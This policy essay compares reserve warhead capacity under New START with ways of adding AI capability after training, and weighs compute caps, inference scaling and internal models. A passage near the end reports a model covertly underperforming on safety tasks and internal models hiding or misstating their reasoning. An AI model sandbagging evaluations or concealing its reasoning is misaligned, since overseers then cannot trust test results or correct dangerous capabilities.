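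The last proposal is that countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. A group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban over two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial ones. Export controls could provide some of the practice. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the United States already needs to know where its exported chips are, and that methods that work against smugglers could later help check a treaty.

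## Warheads that could be put back on missiles

New START did not limit stored warheads or empty places on missiles, so it left both countries with reserve capacity, meaning extra warheads they could soon load. To use that capacity, a country needs room on its missiles, spare warheads that fit, and enough time and trained crews to install them.

The invented force of 690 missiles used earlier carries 1,860 warheads and has room for 3,670. By the simplest measure, its reserve capacity is therefore 1,810 warheads: 960 on the Tridents, 800 on the Minuteman IIIs and 50 on the Peacekeepers. But if the owner had only 1,000 suitable warheads in storage, it could add only those 1,000, and crews loading 100 a month would take ten months. Anyone estimating reserve capacity therefore has to specify how many suitable warheads are in storage and how much time is allowed for loading them.

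### How much each side could add

The real American force can carry more warheads than the United States has to put on it. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) calculated that American missiles and bombers could carry about 4,600 warheads if all were working and fully loaded. It also cited an outside estimate that the United States had about 3,570 long-range warheads, not counting retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

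The Minuteman III has less spare room than is implied by the usual description of a missile that can carry three warheads but is loaded with one. The Congressional Budget Office counts three places on each of the 400 missiles. But according to Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a missile armed with the W87 can carry only one warhead, while a missile armed with the older W78 can carry three. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that about half of the missiles could take three. Adding two warheads to each of 200 missiles would require 400, which is also the number of spare warheads that Knox thinks are available for them.

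The Trident II missile can hold eight warheads. In 2022 American submarines carried 220 of these missiles, with an average of four to five warheads each. Knox estimates that the Navy could load 950 more warheads. Filling all 220 missiles would add only about 790, so Knox's estimate also includes loading about 20 more missiles onto the submarines.

The table gives Knox's figures for both countries, which come from estimates the Federation of American Scientists made in 2025. Bomber weapons count as deployed if they are at a bomber base.

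| | US deployed | US available | Russia deployed | Russia available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | 878 | 1,254 |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 1,920 | 640 | 992 |
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | 200 | 586 |
| Total | 1,670 | 3,500 | 1,718 | 2,832 |

By this count, the United States could add 1,830 warheads and Russia 1,114. On missiles alone, the United States could add 1,350 and Russia 728, an American advantage of nearly two to one.

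The practical difference is probably smaller. A missile with eight warheads is useless for a strike that calls for two, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that planners would want to keep some lightly loaded missiles on each submarine. It considers 400 to 500 extra submarine warheads realistic. With the 400 for the Minuteman IIIs, that makes 800 to 900 extra US warheads, compared with the federation's estimate of 600 to 700 for Russian missiles.

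Russia's figures are also much less certain. Some analysts quoted by Knox believe that Russia could load thousands more warheads than the table shows, because Russia reveals little about its stockpile and can still make warheads in quantity. The United States has struggled to restart production. In 2015 Congress required the government to be able to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, each year by 2030, and officials now admit they will miss that date. So the United States seems to be ahead in a race to load existing warheads, but it might fall behind if the race lasted long enough to require new ones.

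### How long uploading takes and what it costs

Bombers are the quickest to load. Hundreds of their weapons are already at bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks. The Air Force could bring more from a storage site in New Mexico within weeks. Because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, moving those weapons to the bases would not have broken the treaty.

Submarines have to return to port to load warheads, and they do so in rotation. Knox estimates that loading the whole fleet would take about six months.

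Land-based missiles take longest, because a crew has to open each silo and work on the front of the missile. Knox expects the job to take several years, given shortages of staff and equipment. To finish all 200 missiles in three years, crews would have to complete one about every five and a half days. The estimates for submarines and land-based missiles both come from one seminar talk in 2025, so they are rough. Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, expected uploading the land-based missiles to take months.

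If the longer estimate is right, the warheads that would take longest to add, those on silo-based missiles, are also the ones that would most encourage a first strike. A silo with three warheads is a better target than a silo with one, whereas extra warheads on a submarine at sea don't make it easier to find.

Uploading is very cheap compared with the alternatives. The Congressional Budget Office looked at what it would cost the Defense Department to go back to 3,000 deployed warheads, the lower end of START II's limit:

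- Loading more warheads on existing missiles would cost about $100 million once, with nothing extra to pay each year.
- Keeping the current loads and buying more missiles, submarines and bombers would cost $114 billion to $172 billion, plus $3 billion to $8 billion a year.

The cheaper option adds roughly 1,070 warheads, at a little under $100,000 each. The same office's rough estimate for a new warhead is $15 million to $20 million. The $100 million leaves out any warheads the Energy Department might have to make and any new storage buildings, so the total cost could be higher. Adding warheads is also this cheap only until the existing missiles are full. They don't have enough places to reach START I's limit of 6,000, so reaching it would cost at least $88 billion even with heavily loaded missiles.

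Some of the drawbacks of adding warheads are military. The extra weight shortens a missile's range, so some land-based missiles might need new targets, and submarines might have to patrol closer to their targets, with less ocean to hide in. Keeping live nuclear weapons on bombers would also increase the risk of an accident or theft.

The United States could also bring back launchers it took out of service to comply with New START. It removed 50 Minuteman IIIs but kept their silos in working order. It also disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 submarines, 56 in all, which could hold 448 warheads. Korda thought in 2023 that the Navy was unlikely to reopen the tubes, since new submarines would soon replace the old ones. But in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million, about $1.1 million a tube, to reopen them, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. Russia had said in 2018 that it could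 not verify the conversion of these same 56 launchers. The funding suggests that Russia was right to doubt that the change was permanent, though it does not show that the United States broke the treaty.

### Why the United States kept a reserve

In a 2010 review, the Defense Department called the stored warheads a "technical hedge" against problems with American missiles or warheads, and a precaution in case relations with other nuclear powers got much worse.

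The technical argument is that spare warheads could replace ones that fail. Suppose engineers found a fault that disabled all 400 warheads on the Minuteman IIIs. The Navy could make up the number by adding two warheads to each of 200 Tridents, if it had the spares in storage and room on the missiles. Without that room, the United States would have to accept a smaller force until it had repaired or replaced the faulty warheads, which could take years.

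The political argument now concerns China as well as Russia. According to Lewis, China has more than 600 warheads and is on course to have over 1,000 by 2030. A commission set up by Congress argued in 2023 that the United States needed a larger or different force to face both at once. In June 2024 a White House official, Pranay Vaddi, warned that the country might need more deployed warheads within a few years and should be ready to add them. President Biden's nuclear guidance that year did not order an increase. Knox rejects the idea that China is already an equal, and expects an American buildup to encourage a Chinese one.

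The Air Force has changed its warhead plans for the Minuteman III more than once without needing a new missile. In the 1990s it prepared to put a single warhead on all 500 missiles, as START II would have required. That plan disappeared from the Air Force budget after the Bush administration took office. In 2003 an Air Force general told a reporter that the service was considering as many as 800 warheads for the 500 missiles. *To MIRV or Not to MIRV* interprets this as a response to Russia's decision to keep several warheads on its SS-18s and SS-19s. A government review in 2010 restored the policy of one warhead per missile, and the next administration kept it.

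### Why Russia objected

New START set the same warhead limit for the United States and Russia but left them with unequal reserves, because the United States spread its warheads over more missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data* counts 660 deployed American launchers and 505 Russian ones in one exchange of treaty data, and describes the gap as unhealthy for long-term stability.

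A simplified example shows why the number of missiles matters. Suppose two countries each deploy 1,500 warheads, and every missile has room for four. If the first country has 700 missiles and the second has 500, the first has 1,300 empty places and the second has 500. Both obey the limit, but if it lapsed, the first could deploy 2,800 warheads and the second could deploy 2,000.

Loading practices made the difference larger. When the two countries exchanged their first New START data, the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* found support for an old suspicion that Russia normally loaded its missiles fully, while the United States put fewer warheads on each missile than it could carry. Analysts now think Russia has since removed some warheads from its missiles to meet the treaty's limits, which would bring it partway toward the American practice.

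Russia had reason to object to the empty warhead places on American missiles even if it did not believe that the United States was planning an attack. A planner who has to prepare for the other side's largest possible force will count those places even if the treaty does not. American negotiators had the same concern about Russia, and both delegations raised the danger of breakout during the New START talks, according to Knox.

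### Attempts to remove the spare room

Negotiators could have dealt with reserve capacity by requiring each side to remove the empty warhead positions as well as the warheads. START I required this in some cases. For example, a Minuteman III that had warheads removed needed a new platform for its reentry vehicles.

A missile with a platform built for one warhead can still lift three, since the rocket is as powerful as before. But to go back to three, the owner has to make a new platform for every missile and fit it, which takes longer than just fetching warheads from storage and gives the other side more chance to notice. However, START I gave the other side no way to check that the old platforms were gone.

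START II would have dropped the requirement to replace platforms, and New START had nothing like it, probably for several reasons. Keeping the existing platforms let the United States reach lower limits cheaply and preserved the option of putting warheads back, which American planners wanted. New START also let inspectors count the warheads actually on a missile, so the treaty no longer needed a permanent change to the missile to justify a lower count.

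New START limited breakout by capping each country's launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in use. This prevented either country from keeping hundreds of spare missiles ready to deploy, but it did not limit the empty warhead places on the missiles each was allowed to have.

The Minuteman III lost some of its warhead capacity anyway, for reasons that had little to do with a treaty. *To MIRV or Not to MIRV* reports that when the Air Force began moving the Peacekeepers' W87 warheads onto part of the Minuteman force in 2006, the new equipment could hold one or two of them but apparently not three.

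Future American missiles will probably have room for extra warheads again. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement, will carry one warhead and have space for three. It expects all the planned missiles, submarines and bombers to be in service by the early 2040s, with room for about 4,400 warheads, nearly as many as today's forces can carry.

### What happened after New START expired

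In September 2025, President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the central limits for another year. His foreign minister said Washington only had to announce that it would not exceed them. President Trump told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but Washington did not answer it.

The two governments gave mixed signals in the week that New START expired:

- The Russian foreign ministry considered both sides "free to choose their subsequent steps" but said it intended to act responsibly, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*.
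- Trump dismissed New START as "badly negotiated" in a post quoted by the radio station WFMD, and called for experts to work on a new and better treaty.
- The news site Axios reported that negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had come close to an informal arrangement to keep observing the limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, describe it as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, with no verification and no agreed definitions. Neither president had approved it when Axios published the story.
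- The American official Thomas DiNanno, as described earlier, told a disarmament conference that the United States could use its non-deployed warheads if the president ordered it.

Russian officials then said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Russia's offer therefore remained in place, but the United States had made no matching promise.

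In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the end of the limits on Washington's declared readiness to use its reserve, in an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). On 5 August, when a six-month understanding would have run out, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States had declined to hold talks under current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

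There was a sign the same month that the United States might not want many more long-range warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon was drafting a strategy that put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them. That mission requires many warheads, so dropping it would weaken the case for uploading. The draft also put more weight on short-range nuclear weapons, which New START had never limited. But some members of Congress and their staff still wanted a larger force.

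By early December 2026 neither government had announced adding warheads to its missiles, and the specialists who follow the two forces had not reported any uploading. Lewis wrote on 21 November that growing Chinese forces might eventually lead the United States to upload warheads. *STRATDELA #48* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026), a detailed review of the month's news, mentions missile tests, a new Russian missile in a silo and a possible plan to reopen a missile field in Montana, but no added warheads.

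The published estimates changed only slightly. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, roughly 90 more than a year earlier. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) cites an estimate of around 1,770 deployed warheads for each country, which was unchanged from the year before for the United States and about 50 higher for Russia. An increase of 50 is too small to show that Russia had begun putting warheads back on missiles, because researchers had been working without official Russian data for three years.

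None of this rules out uploading on submarines. Lewis and Stein said in February that American submarines might sail with more warheads after their next port visits, and that Russia would have no way to know. By the six-month estimate, the Navy could have loaded the entire fleet by August if it had been ordered to start the day after the treaty expired. American and Russian intelligence agencies may know more, but without inspections and data exchanges, they too have to estimate.

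It is also unknown whether the Navy has started reopening the launch tubes, or whether the understanding reached in Abu Dhabi influenced what either side did.

### Whether a reserve makes a limit hollow

On one view, a limit that leaves so much reserve capacity does little. New START allowed each side 1,550 warheads under its counting rules, but the United States had about 3,500 that it could put on its missiles and bombers within a few years. The treaty moved many warheads into storage without removing the ability to use them. It was also most likely to lapse when relations were bad, which is when a government would most want to redeploy the stored warheads. DiNanno's statement fits this view, because in it an American official treated the reserve as available as soon as the treaty ended.

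The opposite view is that the reserve made the limit acceptable. No court or police force could make the United States or Russia obey New START, and either could have withdrawn at any time. Knox argues that they kept to the limits because both benefited and each expected the other to respond to a large increase. If the United States found out that Russia had secretly added 200 warheads, it could add one warhead to each of 200 Tridents in about six months, without making anything new. Without a reserve, the United States might have demanded a higher limit or refused to sign.

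A related argument is that breakout would not have mattered much. Korda quotes a 2012 study by the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence, which found that even a large Russian increase "would have little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate, mainly because some American submarines are always at sea, where extra Russian warheads cannot reach them. This supports a limit with reserve capacity on both sides, but it also weakens the case for the reserve as a means of response, since the United States would not need to match 1,000 extra Russian warheads if they did not endanger its deterrent.

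The study's conclusion also may not hold as well for Russia. Russia keeps more of its warheads on land, where an attacker can find them, and American warheads have become much better at destroying silos. A Russian planner could reasonably worry more about 1,350 extra American missile warheads than an American planner would about 728 extra Russian ones.

Neither government is reported to have loaded more warheads in ten months, though both were free to do so. This somewhat supports the more optimistic view. But both had built their modernization plans around New START's limits, and changing them takes time even after a government decides to. That delay alone could explain the restraint during the first year.

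Stability depends partly on whether each side can see the other begin to load reserve warheads. A reserve deters cheating if a government can wait for evidence and still respond in time. A government that cannot see the other side's warheads has a reason to add some of its own as a precaution. The American missiles with the most empty places are on submarines, where Russia is least able to tell whether they have been filled.

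## Capability added or held back after training

The Navy uploads a missile by putting warheads into its empty places, so the number of places sets the maximum number of warheads. An AI developer can also add capability after a model's main training run, when a regulator has already counted the compute. The developer can train the model further, let it reason longer before each answer, give it better tools and software, or run more copies of it. Only the number of copies has a maximum that anyone can work out in advance.

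### Expressing gains as training compute

These changes help with different tasks, so researchers convert them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

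1. Test a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and test the model again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the improved score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might score 40 percent on a test without a web browser and 55 percent with one. If models without browsers need 8 × 10^24 FLOP to score 55 percent, the browser's gain is eight, because it raises the score as much as training with eight times the compute would.

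Davidson and colleagues searched published results for small enhanced models that had beaten larger plain ones, rather than running experiments. These comparisons usually gave only a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

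| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Writing 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
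| Agent software | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the post-training enhancements studied improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. But a gain on one test may not carry over to others. One tuning method improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but it did not improve results on many other language tests.

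The models in that study are now obsolete, and developers have kept finding new enhancements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements after pre-training improve efficiency about threefold a year, on top of the gains in pre-training.

### Further training

The biggest enhancement since 2023 has been reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems in long chains of steps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, compares OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, its likely starting point. The gain was about ninefold on a test of PhD-level science. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to training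 compute.

The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier needs 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations. Another 20 percent of that computation would take about six days. If the tenfold estimate held, the result would match a model trained for 290 days without the new method. The estimate is shaky because Epoch AI had to guess which models the companies had started from, and about a tenth of the tests it checked showed essentially no improvement.

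Focusing on post-training can also lower the total training compute that a regulator counts. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Adding capability after training sometimes takes a lot of compute. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such large increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning.

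Training compute still helps predict what post-training can achieve. Among the base models that Zhang and colleagues examined, larger ones sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. After post-training, the best attainable score rose much more steadily with compute. In this respect, training compute resembles a missile's carrying capacity, since it better predicts what a developer could get from a model than what the model does when pre-training ends.

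An outsider would probably not notice the extra training. It takes days instead of months, and reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers.

### Longer reasoning

A developer can let a finished model write more reasoning before it answers, often by changing one setting. The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much difference extra computation can make. Its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves directly from the network's output, and 5,185 when the same network also searched through possible moves. By the usual rating formula, the version without search would beat the other about once in 200,000 games.

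The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of training in Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a mathematics test, the model scored 34 percentage points higher than the older model it probably came from. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes 6 of those points to better reasoning at the same length and 28 to reasoning up to 30 times as long. By his estimate, longer reasoning accounted for 82 percent of the gain on that test, and 63 and 92 percent on two others. Epoch AI had used the same data to estimate a roughly even split.

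Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that larger tasks naturally take more computing, just as they take people more time. On this view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same work. This distinction matters a great deal for forecasting whether AI will be cheaper than human labor, but less for a compute threshold, which doesn't count the extra computing in either case.

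According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), ten times more inference compute can improve results as much as three to ten times more pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. The full range for that increase is roughly 10^26 to 10^28, and a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives about 6 × 10^26. So a model trained exactly at the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might perform like one at or above California's threshold.

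The total computation this takes depends on how many questions the model has to answer. If a model has 70 billion parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer, then at two operations per parameter for each token, an ordinary answer takes 1.4 × 10^14 operations. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much computation takes 1.4 × 10^18, or about an hour on a single H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed. The 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could produce one every four minutes. But a million such answers would take 1.4 × 10^24 operations, more than the whole training run. Heavy inference is therefore more practical for someone who needs a few very good answers, such as a weapons designer, than for a company with millions of customers.

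The gains from reasoning are also limited. Many methods stop improving after inference compute has grown a few hundredfold or thousandfold, and Ord notes that going further takes more research. The earlier paper warned that inference scaling could "break" governance by compute thresholds. The October 2025 version says only that it complicates those thresholds, and argues that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

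The best recent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave leading models much larger budgets than tests usually allow:

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
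| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics sample had only 12 problems. On a separate set of cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the testing did not reach their limit.

### Tools and agent software

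Agent software, often called a harness, controls what information a model receives, which tools it can use and what happens after each step. Anyone with access to a model can improve its harness without changing the weights, and a regulator would not see the improvement unless the developer reported it.

Changing the harness can affect a model's score almost as much as changing the model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found, on a public ranking of software repair, a gap of 19.4 points between the best and worst harnesses for the same model and a gap of 22.8 points between different Claude models with the same harness.

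Better models may need less help from a harness with routine work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23 to 39 percent depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73 to 78 percent. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in repairing known faults. On more open-ended projects, however, they found that only the stronger models could make good use of a complex harness.

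Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether a better harness lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on ones it could already solve. On a legal test, a 20-billion-parameter model with an improved harness beat a 120-billion-parameter model with a basic harness by 16 points when each had one attempt per problem. When the models had repeated attempts and needed only one success, the smaller model lost its lead at the eleventh attempt. After 64 attempts, the larger model had solved 60 percent of the problems and the smaller one 56 percent.

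Sometimes the harness did make a new problem solvable. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the basic harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 tries. The improved harness searched for a name that had come up along the way, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But on the hardest questions in the same test, the small model with the improved harness did worse than the larger one. So far, better software seems to make up for a smaller model mostly on easier work.

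### More copies

Running more copies is the closest match to loading more warheads, because it adds units that an outsider could in principle count. Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster has finished training a model with 200 billion parameters. If the chips worked as efficiently as they did in training, which is optimistic, the cluster could perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and produce about 100 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. If each copy did 100 times as much reasoning per task, the same chips could handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once.

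The developer needs no new hardware to run more copies of the model, since the chips that trained it can run them. Starting the copies takes minutes or hours, and the main drawback is that the chips can't do other work at the same time. A satellite photograph can help an inspector estimate from the building's size how many copies could run there, but not how many are running.

More copies can also solve harder problems, as long as somebody can recognize a right answer. If a model succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts, 500 independent attempts have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one success. But many projects can't be split up this way. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing and recombining their work.

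### What the laws count

The thresholds in California's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ord reads the European AI Act as also counting inference that a developer uses to produce training data. So the main gap is the computing that a finished model uses when it answers or acts. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that none of the thresholds in the European AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary code addressed this use.

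The European code of practice for models above 10^25 FLOP requires developers to consider inference when they assess risk. This requirement doesn't apply to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP unless the European Commission uses its power to designate the model on other grounds. Ord points out that California's law has no such alternative.

Adding inference compute to the threshold would create a new problem, because the same model would be above it for one user and below it for another. New START could count the warheads actually on each missile because that number usually stayed the same from one week to the next, whereas the amount of reasoning a model does can change with every question.

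Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Similarly, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, SALT II counted every missile of that type as carrying several. The rule would be harder to apply to AI, since nearly all leading models now have some reasoning training.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that passes a test of some dangerous skill has that skill, unless it memorized the answers. Failing the test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the testers may have used too small a budget, a poor harness or too few attempts. If a model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, it will fail five in a row about 95 percent of the time, but someone who can make 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

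Scores also depend on how a test handles wrong answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 9 points without feedback and by 25 when the models learned whether each answer was right. A hacker gets this feedback automatically, because an attack either works or doesn't. A test with a fixed budget may also understate the capability of new models more than that of old ones, since the newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets.

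Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers leave a "safety buffer" for later improvements by adding protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Companies have been slow to say how big the buffer should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 25 percent on this point because the company promised to account for the uncertainty but didn't say how large a buffer it left.

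All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. If a model did the same in a test of dangerous skills, a low score would be much less reassuring. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Covers on a missile could also hide things from inspectors, but the warheads did not react to being counted, as a model may react to being tested.

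### Models that stay inside the company

Mills's article in Axios draws on more than two dozen sources who knew of internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to keep future leading models for internal use only, and others think training should stop. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

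Much of this comes from unnamed people, but the companies have themselves confirmed holding back strong models. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model to the public until it had safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August it described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release.

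A company can also hold back part of a model. In September OpenAI announced a broad release of Astra but at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). For most users this works like an empty warhead place, since the ability exists and OpenAI decides who gets it. An outsider can therefore learn little from the public version about what the company can do.

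### What "deployed" should mean

New START limited deployed warheads, so its drafters had to define "deployed". A rule for AI could count a model as deployed when it is trained, when the developer's employees start using it, or when the developer releases it.

Release is the easiest moment to observe, but using it would leave out Model 2. In Ord's reading of the European AI Act, oversight also begins only at release, when a developer places a model on the EU market. But Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, although nobody has worked out what the duties would involve. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

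Counting every trained model would miss none, but a company may train dozens of versions and discard most of them. The end of training is also hard to define, because developers save copies along the way and can resume from any of them. A saved model does nothing until someone runs it, but a thief could copy it and run it elsewhere.

Internal use seems the best point to start the main safety checks, provided that the term includes testing. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Mills attributes it to unreleased models. Checks that started only once employees were using those models for ordinary work would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to this approach, with its testing before internal use.

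A law can use different definitions for different requirements. New START limited warheads only on deployed missiles, but its separate cap on launchers included those not in use. An AI law could similarly require protection against theft from the start of training, an assessment before internal use and further checks before release.

### Loading and copying

Crews load warheads one missile at a time, with cranes and trucks. Refilling the Minuteman IIIs could take years, and the open silos might be visible in satellite images.

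A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, copying it from one server to another takes a little over five minutes. If every server that has the file copies it to another, the number of copies doubles each time, so all 12,500 eight-chip servers in the 100,000-chip cluster could have the new weights in about 75 minutes. An update to the instructions or agent software is a much smaller file and could reach them in seconds.

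The company can undo a change just as quickly on servers it controls, but it can't recall published or stolen weights. Overhead images of the data center wouldn't reveal the change or its reversal.

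## The argument from warhead caps to AI caps, premise by premise

The case for copying the missile treaties rests on four premises:

1. A limit can hold below what the hardware allows.
2. The unit that inspectors count is close to the danger people fear.
3. Exceeding the limit takes a visible act, which leaves the other side time to respond.
4. Both sides gain from equal restraint.

If all four premises hold for AI, governments can cap it without dismantling any chips. But each premise can fail separately. If the second fails, both sides might keep to a cap that protects nobody. If the third fails, neither side could safely rely on the cap, and if the fourth fails, at least one side would refuse to sign.

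### A limit below what the hardware allows

This premise held well for missiles. The United States could have deployed about 3,500 warheads but stayed within New START's limit of 1,550 counted warheads, and it has not announced adding any since the treaty expired.

AI has no comparable record. Anthropic and OpenAI have held back strong models, but they did so voluntarily, after training them. No law in force in the United States or the European Union has stopped a developer from starting a training run it had enough chips to complete.

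Restraint is more expensive for AI than for warheads. Leaving a warhead position on a missile empty costs the owner almost nothing. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and chips become obsolete within a few years, so the owner has a strong reason to use them fully.

The best reply is that a cap on training doesn't leave chips idle. The owner can still use them to serve customers and train smaller models, and so loses only the extra profit from a bigger model. This seems right, but it also means the chips stay powered, connected and staffed, so the owner could begin a forbidden run the same day.

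### A unit close to the danger

Warheads were a fairly good unit for a cap, even though better fuzes made some of them more effective. Training compute is a worse one, because the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. Even supporters of a cap accept this. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on training compute but says it would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

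Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole comparison. Michaela Dodge studies security policy at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They accuse both the American and the Chinese AI plans of July 2025 of a "category error", which is to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what goes into it: computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. One model can do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins on the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it.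 That has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

The objection combines a claim that inspectors can't count the inputs to AI with a claim that counting them would miss the danger.

The claim about counting is the weaker one. Dodge and Hochberg write that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". But they also want the United States to deny China advanced chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools as broadly as possible, and enforcing that requires knowing where the chips are and who is using them. Their examples of leaks count against export controls as well as caps. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. However, export controls need no consent from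 the rival and still slow it down if they leak, whereas a treaty requires access to the rival's data centers, and one large leak could ruin it.

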